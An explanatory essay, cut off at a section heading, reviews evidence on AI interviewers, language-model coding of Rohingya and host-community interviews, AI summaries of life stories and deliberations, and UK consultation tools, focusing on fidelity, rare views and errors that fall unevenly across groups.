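In the study by Gheyi and colleagues, published in July 2026, all 66 participants lived in Brazil. Half talked to an AI interviewer about refactoring (reorganising program code without changing what it does), and half about using generative AI in Scrum, a way of organising a team's work. Participants pasted the AI's summary, written under set headings, into an online form, and the researchers did not systematically keep the conversations. The summaries ranged from 66 to 2,371 words, with a median of 442.

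Sixty-one submissions were summaries in the expected format. Three others contained pieces of the conversation, one contained answers without the headings, and one contained only the chatbot's offer to help structure some content. The form may have caused some of these exceptions, because it asked people for a "transcript" when the interviewer had produced a summary.

The two submissions on the wrong topic were about refactoring, although the form recorded a Scrum interview. The person had either ticked the wrong box or pasted the wrong text, and the researchers could not tell which. They sensibly left both submissions out when describing what people said about each topic.

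Sixty of the 66 participants (90.9%) rated the interview experience positively, 63 found the questions clear, and 59 said they would do it again. Only 13 said that the follow-up questions had helped them give more detailed answers. These figures cover only people who finished and submitted something, and the researchers have no count of those who gave up.

None of this measures whether a summary accurately reports what the participant said. Suppose a developer tells the interviewer, "I let the tool rename things, but I'd never let it move code between classes. We lost a weekend to that once." The summary reads, "Confidence in tools: the participant trusts automated refactoring tools." The heading is correct, the topic matches the form, and the developer enjoyed the interview, so the submission would pass the format check and add one more positive rating. But the summary presents her warning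 as an endorsement. She might have noticed the error if she had read the summary closely, but she had finished the interview and only had to paste the text into a box.

Gheyi and colleagues make no claim about fidelity, which limits what we can learn about software work from their study. In the summaries, developers often said that tests gave them confidence after refactoring. Earlier research has documented the danger of trusting tests that cover too little of the code, but this danger was not prominent in the summaries. The developers may not have thought of it, the interviewer may not have asked, or the summaries may have left it out. Each possibility would lead to a different conclusion about how developers work, and the researchers say they cannot determine whether participants discussed the issue.

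With the transcripts, the team could have settled this quickly by searching for the word "test". They could also have compared each summary with its conversation and counted what the model had added, dropped or changed. They could have checked whether the questions were as generic as 19 of the participants thought, and they could probably have found out which interview the two mismatched people had actually done.

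Keeping transcripts raises privacy concerns because people who talk about their work mention clients and employers. Fifteen of the 66 selected privacy as a weakness. But the conversations had already passed through ChatGPT on the participants' own accounts, so not collecting them mainly protected people from the researchers. The team now advises others to collect full transcripts when possible. Participants could remove names before sharing transcripts, which would still leave enough to check most of a summary.

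### What people change when they see the record

Researchers were sending people their interviews to check long before AI interviewers existed. In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) counted the replies and corrections they received. They had interviewed 51 people about cancer screening policy in Canada, mostly officials, health system leaders and experts, for an average of 50 minutes. A researcher compared every transcript with the recording, then emailed it to the interviewee and invited corrections. Twenty-two people replied, and 16 of them made changes.

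| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Rewording or better grammar | 204 |
| New statement added | 43 |
| Transcription error or gap corrected | 39 |
| Statement removed | 39 |
| Forgotten detail filled in | 11 |
| Wrong detail corrected | 6 |

The 39 corrected errors had survived a check against the recording, so the interviewees found things that the researcher could not, such as a name muffled on the tape. The six wrong details are a stronger reason to ask participants. If someone says "Dr Smith" when he means Dr Jones, a perfect transcript will contain "Dr Smith", and comparing it with the recording won't reveal the mistake.

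Most of the changes had nothing to do with accuracy, though. Participants tidied their grammar, and seven removed statements, including two who took out particularly important or controversial remarks. They had every right to do so, and the researchers left those remarks out of the analysis. But the changes made many transcripts less faithful to the interviews, and left the study with a mix of edited and unedited transcripts.

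Some interviewees admitted they had not read their transcripts carefully because the transcripts were too long. Hagens and colleagues conclude that a researcher should check the transcript first and then contact interviewees with specific questions, such as how to spell a name or which word is missing from a sentence. They concede that this would miss incorrect details, since the researcher would not know to ask about them.

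Other studies report few corrections, which is hard to interpret. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 7 of 31 focus group participants accepted an offer to review their transcripts. Four gave minor feedback, none of which affected the analysis. *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals* describes a more thorough procedure. Each of the 15 participants received a printed transcript in a sealed envelope within a week of the interview and had up to seven days to mark it. Twelve confirmed it without changes and three made small clarifications. The transcripts may well have been nearly perfect, since two researchers had prepared them within 24 hours. But participants who only skimmed the pages, or who did not want to trouble the researchers, would have produced the same result.

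Checking a transcript also doesn't show participants how researchers later interpret it. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) describes another approach, used in a study of 63 people with melanoma, a serious skin cancer. After analysing all the interviews, the researchers sent participants a four-page report with the main findings, illustrative quotes and empty spaces for comments, and asked whether the results matched their experience. Four pages are much easier to read than a transcript, and the empty spaces encourage people to comment. But the report combines everyone's answers, so a participant who finds that it does not fit her cannot tell whether the researchers misread her interview or most people had a different experience.

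The same paper discusses the anthropologist Sue Estroff's 1995 concern that patients may accept whatever researchers say about them, much as they accept a doctor's decision about treatment. The Canadian officials who struck out sentences freely were senior people who dealt with documents for a living. A farmer who hopes that the organisation behind the interview will repair his village's pump has more reason than they did to say that the summary is fine. Birt and colleagues also warn that rereading an interview can distress people who have since become more ill, and that people who do not recognise their own experience in the findings may feel unheard.

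They add that researchers should decide beforehand whether they have the time and willingness to redo the analysis if participants disagree. Without both, participants spend their time on a review in which their objections change nothing.

### Questions that people can refuse

A participant check is most likely to work when it asks about something specific, comes soon after the answer and makes disagreeing easy. NORC's chatbot met the first two conditions by asking about a single code seconds after the person had typed the answer, but most of the wrong codes still got through because "yes" was the easy reply. The Brazilian summaries were also ready at once, but each covered a whole interview, and the form asked people to submit the text but didn't ask whether anything in it was wrong. None of these studies compared early checks with later ones, so the case for asking soon rests mainly on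 people's tendency to forget what they said.

An AI interviewer can make it easier for participants to disagree by offering two plausible readings without favouring either. After a flood interview, it could ask, "Did the siren stay silent, or did it sound where you couldn't hear it? Or was it something else?" Participants can't answer that by politely agreeing, and either answer is useful to whoever has to fix the siren. A team can't check every sentence this way, so it should choose the few statements on which a finding or decision is likely to depend.

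Another way is to tell people that there is a mistake to find. The interviewer could read out five short statements, say that at least one of them is wrong, and ask which. If the team has planted the error itself, it also learns how closely people are checking. Suppose 100 participants each get one planted error and 60 of them notice it, and that they also report 12 real errors. If the real errors are as easy to notice as the planted ones, there were about

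12 / 0.60 = 20

real errors in the statements, of which people missed eight. Real errors are often subtler than planted ones, so 20 is more likely to be too low than too high. None of the studies here tried this, and a team would have to remove the planted errors afterwards and explain them to participants.

Both methods also suit people who have trouble reading, because the interviewer can ask the questions aloud in the participant's own language. A participant who can't read a written summary may approve it rather than say so.

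## Coding interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh

An AI interviewer can ask a participant about a doubtful statement during the call, but researchers often code interviews months later, when they won't be contacting her again. They then have to judge an agent's codes against those of trained people who have read the same transcripts. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) did this in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, with interviews from Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh where Rohingya refugees live in camps near Bangladeshi communities. The language models they tested made systematic errors, which for many codes varied with characteristics of the speaker, such as a parent's years of schooling.

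### What parents hoped for

Human interviewers asked parents about their hopes and dreams for their children and what they had done to help the children achieve them. The conversations lasted about 10 minutes on average, according to *Qualitative Analysis with Representative Samples*, a World Bank blog post by Ashwin and Rao. The study has 2,407 transcripts, with an average of 12.6 questions and answers each. Answers average 13.7 words, so a typical transcript contains only about 170 words from the parent. The families had also taken part in a household survey that covered schooling, income, possessions and traumatic experiences, so the researchers could later test whether the models' errors varied with any of these.

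The coding uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor or finishing secondary school, and aspirations, which concern values such as living with dignity or being a good human being. For example, "I want my daughter to be a teacher" is an ambition, while "I want her to be someone people trust" is an aspiration. The team wanted open interviews because it is easy to write a survey question about how many years of school a parent wants for a child, but harder to write one about dignity. Other codes cover what the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai calls navigational capacity, meaning what parents can do, or plan to do, to achieve these hopes.

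Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts closely, developed 25 codes from them and coded 789 interviews. They decided whether each code applied to each question-and-answer pair, and a pair could have several codes. The comparison with language models uses 19 of the codes: two for aspirations (religious and secular), ten for ambitions and seven for capacity, including "low budget" and "reliance on God".

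Interviewees spoke Bengali or Rohingya, and the Rohingya interviews were transcribed into Bengali. A program then translated all the transcripts into English for the models. Neither the paper nor the blog post states outright which version the sociologists read. The blog post describes the translation into English before the selection of transcripts for coding, which suggests that they read the English.

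The language the sociologists read affects what the comparison can show. If they read English, they and the models shared every translation error, so a mistranslated hope that both gave the same wrong code counted as agreement. If they read Bengali, some of the models' apparent mistakes were the translator's. Those mistakes could be more common in the refugees' interviews, because only the Rohingya interviews had been translated twice.

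### One prompt for each code

The team tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them tuned for chat. These models are so old that nobody would choose them for this work at the end of 2026. The results show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it would with a current model.

The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each code, with a definition and four worked examples. Each example gave a short explanation before the label, to encourage the model to reason before deciding. The model received one question and answer at a time. In the published example, a parent hopes that a boy in his first year of school will memorise the Quran and later teach in a madrasa, a religious school. All three models correctly coded this as a religious aspiration.

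The prompt for secular aspirations followed Callard's distinction less closely. It included "achieving professional success", which sounds much more like an ambition, and one of its worked examples gave the label to a parent who wanted children to be responsible, hardworking and successful in their careers. The prompt for each kind of aspiration also excluded the other kind. If a parent said, "I want him to be an honest man who prays every day," the sociologists could assign both codes, but a model that followed both prompts exactly would assign neither.

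Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT assigned both codes too often, and it overused the secular one far more. The prompt's loose definition may explain part of this, so the figure reflects both the model and the prompt. A team using a newer model would still have to write a definition, and could easily make it too loose again. Someone planning schools from ChatGPT's counts would conclude that religious hopes were a minor theme, although the sociologists found them nearly as common as secular ones.

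### High accuracy on rare codes

Ashwin and colleagues compared the language models with an older approach, in which researchers train a small model for each code on the sociologists' decisions. Ashwin, Rao and colleagues had developed this approach for the same interviews in *A Method to Scale-Up Interpretative Qualitative Analysis*. The World Bank's free software for it, *iQual*, by default turns each text into weighted word counts and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how likely a code is to apply. For this study, the team also tried other methods, including small neural networks, and kept the best one for each code. It then tested all the models against the human codes on 200 interviews that had not been used to train the small models.

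| Model | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained models | 96.9% | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT | 90.9% | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 85.4% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 85.1% | 0.27 |

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no decisions that matched the sociologists'. ChatGPT's 90.9% looks respectable until one considers how rare many of the codes are. Take an invented set of 1,000 answers, of which 20 express a hope that the child will move abroad. Three coders go through them:

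| Coder | Correct codes | False codes | Missed | Accuracy | Share of assigned codes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 86 | 4 | 91% | 16% |
| B | 12 | 22 | 8 | 97% | 35% |
| C, who never assigns the code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98% | None assigned |

Coder A finds most of the parents who want their children to emigrate, but also assigns the code to 86 parents who never mentioned emigration. A researcher looking for quotations would open 102 passages and find only 16 useful ones, which is tedious but makes the errors obvious. A researcher who only counts codes would report that 10.2% of answers mention emigration, when the true figure is 2%. Coder C is useless even though it has the highest accuracy.

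A model has 980 chances to assign this code wrongly and only 20 chances to miss it, so false codes pile up even when the model is right about most individual answers. The F1 score takes account of this by ignoring the many answers that are correctly left uncoded:

F1 = 2 × correct codes / (2 × correct codes + false codes + missed codes).

Coder A scores 32/122 ≈ 0.26, B scores 24/54 ≈ 0.44 and C scores 0. The small trained models average 0.54, which is the best score in the study but not especially high. If false and missed codes are equally common, only about 54% of the codes these models assign are right.

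### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Researchers can live with a fair number of errors if they fall equally on everyone. Let *p* be the share of answers in a group to which a code truly applies, *m* the share of those that the model misses, and *f* the share of the other answers to which it wrongly assigns the code. The share of answers with the code is then

*p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

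If the miss rate *m* and the false-code rate *f* are the same for refugees and hosts, the measured difference between the groups shrinks to (1 − *m* − *f*) times its true size. With no misses and 8% false codes, a real gap of 10 points appears as 9.2. If there is no real gap, the model's errors do not create one.

Now suppose the model wrongly assigns a code more often to refugees than to hosts. A study has 500 answers from refugees and 500 from hosts, and 50 parents in each group have no ambition for their child. The model correctly codes all of these parents as lacking ambition, but it also gives that code to 12% of the remaining refugees and 4% of the remaining hosts.

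| Group | Correct codes | False codes | Share coded "no ambition" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 50 | 54 | 20.8% |
| Hosts | 50 | 18 | 13.6% |

The model codes about 92.8% of the answers correctly, a higher share than ChatGPT did in the real study. Yet its errors create a false gap of 7.2 points between refugees and hosts. A standard significance test would put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about one in 400. With ten times as many interviews, the false gap would be the same size but even more statistically significant. If the 72 false codes had been split evenly between the two groups, both would have come out at 17.2%.

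To look for such unevenness, Ashwin and colleagues calculated each model's error for every interview. They then used a regression to estimate how well characteristics such as refugee status, the parent's schooling, household income and the sex of the eldest child predicted the error, and an F-test to check whether all the characteristics together predicted it better than chance would. Even if errors are unrelated to the characteristics, about one test in 20 will come out positive at the usual 5% level.

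ChatGPT's errors failed the test for 10 of the 19 codes, and the errors of each Llama 2 version failed it for eight. The small trained models' errors failed it for one, about as many as chance alone would produce. All three language models failed on the same five codes: no ambition, high educational ambition, unspecified educational ambition, low ability to help the child, and low awareness of how to help.

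"No ambition" is the most uncomfortable of these, because ChatGPT was more likely to apply it where the sociologists had not if the parent had little education. With the other characteristics held equal, ChatGPT's overuse of the code fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional year of the parent's schooling, or about six points between a parent with no schooling and one with ten years. One of the prompt's examples may have contributed, because it gave the code to a parent who could not afford to send a son to school. However, household income and possessions did not significantly predict ChatGPT's errors on this code, so the example is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

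Ashwin and colleagues compare the overuse of codes to preconceptions a model has learned from its training data. This seems a plausible cause in interviews with Rohingya parents, about whom the training data presumably contained very little, but the experiment does not separate the effect of preconceptions from that of prompt wording or translation quality.

The counts also warrant some caution. The characteristics explained only 1% to 12% of the variation in ChatGPT's errors, depending on the code. The regression also included the survey round, meaning the wave of interviews a conversation belonged to. For ChatGPT's "high ability" code, the round was the only variable that was individually significant at the 5% level. Part of what the test detected may therefore be a difference between two rounds of fieldwork, perhaps in how the interviewers probed, rather than between kinds of people.

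The small models' good result is probably overstated as well. The test used 667 interviews, but the team had held back only 200 from training. At least 467 were therefore available for training the small models, and a model usually makes fewer errors on texts it has already seen. The overlap doesn't affect the language models' results, since they had seen none of the sociologists' decisions apart from the examples in their prompts, but the contrast between one code and ten is likely to be exaggerated.

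### A false finding about sons

These errors can change a study's conclusions. For example, the code "low educational ambition" applies when a parent wants a child to go no further than the end of secondary school. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed this significantly more often than hosts. In ChatGPT's coding, the difference disappeared, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

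ChatGPT's codes also indicated that parents more often had low educational ambitions when their eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' codes showed no significant difference, though the estimate was higher for girls. When the researchers enlarged the sample by using the small models to code the remaining interviews, the higher estimate for girls became marginally significant. A charity relying on ChatGPT's codes might have campaigned to keep boys in school and overlooked the refugees.

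ChatGPT's coding alone would not have alerted the charity to the error. Each label came with a sensible-looking explanation, and it is easy to invent a plausible reason for boys to leave school early, such as having to earn money. The error became visible only because sociologists had coded the same interviews.

### Newer models and reversed conclusions

*Sociological Methods & Research* published a revised version online in May 2025 and in print in August 2026. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) kept the title and added Llama 3 to the keywords. In the abstract, they still conclude that language models can introduce bias and that small trained models produce less of it, but they give no separate result for Llama 3. They slightly softened their advice on training a small model, from "probably preferable" in 2023 to "may be preferable" in 2025. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so even the revised study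 covers much older models than those researchers use now.

The test of GPT-5.4 by Ivey and colleagues suggests that current models agree with human readers much better than models from 2023 did, which leaves fewer errors to distort the results. But an average over all speakers does not show whether the remaining errors fall mostly on one group. In the invented example above, 72 errors in 1,000 answers were enough to produce a convincing false finding.

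*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how much a researcher's choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion. In 68.3% of the cases where a real effect existed, at least one combination of the two produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. Some combination led to some kind of wrong conclusion in at least 94% of cases, and some combination led to the right one in at least 96%.

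It would be a mistake to read the 68.3% as the share of studies that get their results backwards. It measures what someone could achieve by trying many combinations and keeping the one they liked. If each combination had only a 2% chance of reversing a result, independently of the others, a person who tried 57 of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 0.68.

The risk is much smaller for a researcher who picks one sensible prompt and sticks to it, and *Large Language Model Hacking* also found that the risk falls as models get larger. But few people stick to their first prompt. Someone who rewrites the definition of "no ambition" until the results look reasonable is unintentionally running the same search, and will probably stop when the results match what they expected. Finalizing the prompts before looking at any group differences prevents this. Requiring a finding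 to hold across several models and prompts also makes reversals harder to obtain.

The same point applies to the Bangladesh study, which used one prompt per code. ChatGPT might have come closer to the sociologists' ratio with a tighter definition of secular aspirations, or done worse with different examples.

### Is a small trained model better?

Ashwin and colleagues argue that a team needs expert codes even if it uses a language model, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the model is biased. They add that once the team has those codes, it may as well train a small model on them. The argument for expert codes holds up well and doesn't depend on which language model a team uses, but the argument for training a small model is more open to question.

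The comparison in Bangladesh favored the small models, which could learn from up to 589 coded interviews, or about 7,400 questions and answers, while ChatGPT received a definition and four examples for each code. The small models surely learned some habits of these particular sociologists, such as how they distinguished a modest ambition from none. A fairer test would have given ChatGPT many more of the same examples, or trained it further on them. The researchers also used ChatGPT to reword the coded exchanges, so that the small models had more text to learn from. The F1 score barely changed (0.541 compared with 0.542), and the resulting models failed the F-test on three codes instead of one.

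Training also tends to need more expert coding than checking does, especially for rare codes. If a code applies to 2% of answers, 589 interviews contain about 150 examples of it. A hundred interviews contain about 25, which is enough to notice that a model greatly overuses the code but very little to train on. In the World Bank post's simulations with 200 to 700 coded interviews, however, adding the small models' codes for the remaining interviews made both of the estimates it examined more precise at every sample size.

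A prompt is easier to change than a small trained model. If the sociologists decide halfway through that "wants the child to return to Myanmar" should have its own code, anyone can add a prompt for it in a few minutes, but training a small model on it requires rereading hundreds of interviews. The advantage is smaller than it looks because someone still has to code enough interviews to test the new prompt.

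A test in Swahili gives some further support for the small models. In *AI in qualitative research*, Singh and Kumar used more than 4,000 answers from a phone survey in Tanzania about people's main jobs. Human coders had sorted the answers into 21 occupations. Language models from around 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the same occupation as the coders in roughly 80% to 87% of cases. A small model adapted to Swahili and trained on labelled examples reached 89.3%.

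That is a lead of only about two points over the best language models, on a task far simpler than telling an aspiration from an ambition. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did slightly worse than GPT-4, so a team can't assume that each release will code its data better than the last. Singh and Kumar compared overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the errors varied with the speaker, though they easily could. For example, one ambiguous answer, "selling chickens", could mean farming or retail. If mostly women gave that answer and a model always coded it as retail, the survey would undercount women in farming.

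In the lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science*, Berk (2025) suggests prompting a language model for fewer than 10,000 texts and training one's own for far more than 100,000, with human codes as a check in both cases. The Bangladesh interviews fall between these thresholds, with about 30,000 questions and answers. This rule of thumb is about effort and budget and does not address bias.

A team starting now should use expert codes to choose between small trained models and a current language model. Once it has paid for several hundred coded interviews, it can train the small models on some of them, prompt the language model, and compare both on the rest with little extra work. The comparison should include each group's error rates as well as overall accuracy, since a model with slightly more errors may be the better choice if they are spread evenly across groups. The team can also use the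 expert codes to correct estimates based on a language model's labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares methods for doing this.

All of this depends on the sociologists' codes being correct. If the sociologists had been too quick to see a lack of ambition in parents with little schooling, the small models would have learned the same bias. Their errors would still have looked random, because the test counts only departures from the human codes. A language model that treated those parents fairly would have failed the test. To detect this bias, a team would need a second reading by people with a different background, such as Rohingya speakers from the camps working from the original recordings.

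## Summaries of life stories, workshops and consultations

In the Bangladesh study, the sociologists could check a model's codes one at a time, because each was a yes-or-no decision about a short answer. Summaries are harder to check because two good researchers can summarise the same interview differently without either being wrong. Most tests of summaries therefore rely on people who know the interviews well, or on members of the public who can say whether a summary includes their view.

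### Life stories

Interviewers for the Foley Longitudinal Study of Adulthood asked Americans to describe their lives as chapters of a book. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three language models summarise 154 of these accounts and list each person's core values. The accounts average about 3,500 words. The team used very small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because their privacy agreement allowed only models they could run on their own secure machines. Teams with sensitive field data often face the same restriction.

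One woman's story shows how a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still change what the story is about. According to a human-written summary, she had a happy childhood, but her parents struggled for money and both her brothers had severe health problems, so she chose office work for the pay. The training for her first position overwhelmed her so much that she didn't take the job. She recovered slowly, found a position at another company and did well there. One of the models wrote that she had a "happy and relatively simple childhood", worked in various administrative roles and became a top performer. It listed "resilience" among her values but left out the crisis she had recovered from. None of this contradicts the human summary, but it describes steady success instead of recovery from a crisis.

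Other summaries were wrong. One man described doing well at school and then sliding into addiction, partly because of his family. The model wrote that his entire life had revolved around addiction. It described a Black interviewee who had grown up with few positive experiences of white people as having a "hatred for white people".

The team first used software to compare the summaries with the interviews. The summaries shared about as many words with the originals for every group, but one model's summaries strayed furthest from the original meaning when the stories were Black men's. Summaries also tended to make white men's stories more positive. The team then ran the same stories again with one sentence added to the prompt, for example that the interviewee was a Black man. With this addition, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among Black men's values, and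 one listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Since the stories were the same, researchers who don't need to give the model such details should probably leave them out.

Three psychology students who work with these interviews then read eight of them in full and rated the summaries.

| Model | Faithfulness (1 to 4) | Gender stereotype present | Racial stereotype present |
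|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 3.12 | 21% | 10% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2.71 | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2.71 | 23% | 10% |

All the racial stereotypes were in summaries of Black interviewees' stories. Subbiah and colleagues also suggest that larger models may add more bias, but they have very little evidence for this. If each model wrote one summary per interview, the 4% would result from one of three raters objecting to one summary (1/3 × 1/8 ≈ 0.04). One more objection, to another summary that had two raters, would raise it to 10%. Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the shifts their software measured as small, and accept that some of the models may be good enough to use.

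The raters' written comments are more worrying than the scores. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary mentioned a father's murder as a plain fact, and one omitted the sexual abuse that a woman had discussed at length, possibly because developers train models to avoid such subjects. The team had to discard the raters' answers about omissions because the raters thought the summaries covered the whole interview rather than just the life chapters, so the study has examples of omissions but no rate. The prompt also asked how each person finds meaning in life, which may have pushed the models toward uplifting stories.

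### Three objectors among twenty

Combining many people's accounts adds another round of selection. One method is to summarise each conversation and then summarise the summaries. *Collaborating with AI as a Team Member in Qualitative Research Analysis* (Barnard, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at Stby, a design research agency. In one project, Google's NotebookLM drew long lists of findings from interview transcripts, and ChatGPT condensed them for the client. ChatGPT never received the transcripts, for privacy reasons, so the researchers had to check for themselves whether its shorter sentences still matched what people had told the interviewers.

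The other common method is to group similar remarks into named themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains how a tool used by the British government does this. Several model runs read the responses in batches, in shuffled order, and propose themes. Another step merges duplicates, and people then edit the list. Finally, several models label each response with the themes it mentions, and a label is kept only if most of the models agree on it.

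The first method can leave out a minority's objection, as an invented workshop shows. Twenty villagers discuss a proposed embankment. Seventeen want it, eight of them only if the government pays for the land. Three object because it would push floodwater onto their fields on the opposite bank. The villagers sit at random at four tables of five. One agent summarises each table and keeps any point that at least two people made. A second agent merges the four summaries and keeps any point that appears in at least two.

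The first objector can sit anywhere. The chance that the other two both end up at different tables from the first and from each other is

15/19 × 10/18 ≈ 0.44.

If the three objectors sit at different tables, their objection disappears from all four summaries. If two or three of them share a table, that table's summary includes the objection, but the second agent drops it because no other summary does. The objection therefore never reaches the final report, wherever the three sit, even though 15% of the workshop raised it.

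Language models don't apply such exact rules, but an instruction to report the "main points" has a similar effect. A summary can lose qualifications just as easily. If nine residents say yes unconditionally and a tenth says "Yes, if they pay for the land", the shortest way to combine their answers is to write that residents support the embankment.

Grouping remarks into themes keeps the three objections in the count, but the theme's name can still hide them. If five supporters worry about noise during construction, a model might group them with the three objectors under "concerns about the embankment", with eight mentions. A planner would then expect complaints about noise and not know that the embankment will flood someone's fields. A sentence or two is enough to keep the disagreement: "Seventeen of 20 support the embankment, eight of them only if the government pays for the land. Three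 oppose it because it would flood their fields."

### Minority opinions in public deliberations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how much of this happens with real opinions. The researchers collected written answers to ten questions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each question, and had five models summarise samples of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, including how well it represented them. The researchers trained a small model on most of these ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

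To study minority opinions, the researchers asked 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries were less representative of the people who said yes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. That scale covers eight points of the extended rating scale used in training, so the gaps correspond to up to about 0.64 points for tariffs and 0.16 for AI on the 1-to-5 scale that people had filled in.

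The team also used software to pick out answers with unusual content, and found gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When it split the answers at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The two methods of finding a minority picked mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. People who considered themselves a minority often wrote hesitantly, for example that more data on tariffs was needed. The answers picked out by software included one from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha.

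Some of these losses matter more than others. Leaving the kombucha out of a summary of a thousand opinions misleads no one, but leaving out the people who want more data makes the public look more decided than it is.

The gaps also depend on the judge, whose scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same comparison). The judge may give low scores to any summary of a hesitant answer, even one that reports the hesitation properly. The random split rules out differences in group size as an explanation for the gaps, but not this one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and does not compare their summaries with ones written by people.

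### Consult and its reviewers

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built Consult to sort the free-text answers. Consult proposes themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns the themes to every response. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology ministry's official record of the tool, describes this as an initial stage before further analysis by civil servants.

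Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the first test of the AI tool Consult on a live consultation, about Scottish rules for non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) summarises the government's figures for a third consultation, on water regulation, in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for £240 and experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

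| Consultation | Consult agreed with people | People agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 60% | 62% (in an earlier evaluation) |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 65% |
| Water regulation | 83% (with at least one of two groups) | 55% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that Consult is about as good as a person, or better, because reviewers in the first two tests saw its themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. Someone who barely read the response and clicked "save" counted as agreeing. The median time per response was 23 seconds in the Scottish test and 19 in the benefits test, although reviewers spent longer on longer answers.

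Starting from ticked boxes also makes reviewers look further from each other than from Consult. Suppose two reviewers each change Consult's themes for 27% of responses, independently of each other. Each agrees with Consult on 73%, but both leave the same response alone only

0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 53%

of the time. On the rest they agree only if they happen to make the same change. This would be true even if every change corrected a real mistake and each reviewer merely missed some that the other caught. In the benefits test, reviewers matched on 65%, probably because they tended to change the same difficult responses. The result says little about whether Consult or the reviewers were better at the task.

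The 83% for water regulation can't be compared directly with the 55% agreement between the two groups, because Consult had two chances to agree. If agreement means identical themes, then out of 100 responses the two groups matched each other on 55, and Consult matched neither group on 17. If all 17 were among the 55, Consult matched both groups on 38 responses and one group on the other 45, an average of 60.5 per group. If none were, it matched both on 55 and one on 28, an average of 69. The fair comparison with 55% is therefore between about 61% and 69%, which is still good but less impressive than 83%.

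The Department for Transport evaluated its own tool both with and without this head start. The tool's F1 score for assigning themes was 0.93 when researchers corrected its output and 0.75 when people and the tool worked separately. Some of this difference probably comes from people accepting the tool's output, but not all of it, because the two tests used different questions. Working separately, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% on individual questions. About half of the tool's own themes matched nothing on the human lists. People may have missed these themes or thought them too minor, or the tool may have invented them, and the Department for Transport does not distinguish between these cases.

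The annex to the benefits evaluation also reports an odd result for Consult's sorting of answers that came through a campaign website. In the first round of checks, Consult's F1 scores against two sets of reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was 0.48. In the second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. Revised themes may explain part of the increase, but the Incubator for AI doesn't say what changed. A single score from such a test depends heavily on how the reviewers worked.

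### Rankings and rare themes

The evaluators argue that errors in individual responses matter less than the order of the themes, since officials mostly want to know which views were most common. On one Scottish question, the reviewers' corrections kept the same three themes at the top but swapped the first two, although the evaluators report that the top three "remain unchanged". Consult counted 318 responses for the leading theme and 277 for the next, and the corrected counts were 250 and 329. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

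In the benefits test, the Incubator for AI left themes below 5% of responses out of the ranking comparison, because small changes in their counts can change their rank a lot. That makes sense for a ranking, but this test therefore can't show what happens to rare views. On a question with 4,000 responses, the comparison would omit a theme that 190 people raised.

The Scottish reviewers marked 793 responses as "Other", meaning that no theme on the list fitted. Consult did so only 47 times. The reviewers sometimes used the label by mistake, and sometimes as a place to put negative comments. But when the officials went back to these responses, they often felt that Consult's original, longer list of themes had covered them. Consult and the officials had lost those views when they shortened the list. The officials concluded that they should have changed the original themes less. In the benefits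 test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses.

The Department for Transport's tool partly addresses this problem by keeping a separate list of "golden insights", views that only a few people mention but that may matter for policy. Human reviewers kept about nine in ten of these without substantial changes, but this doesn't measure how many rare views the tool missed. The views of the villagers on the opposite bank would belong on such a list, because a flooded field can be important even if few people mention it.

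### How people flatten and disagree

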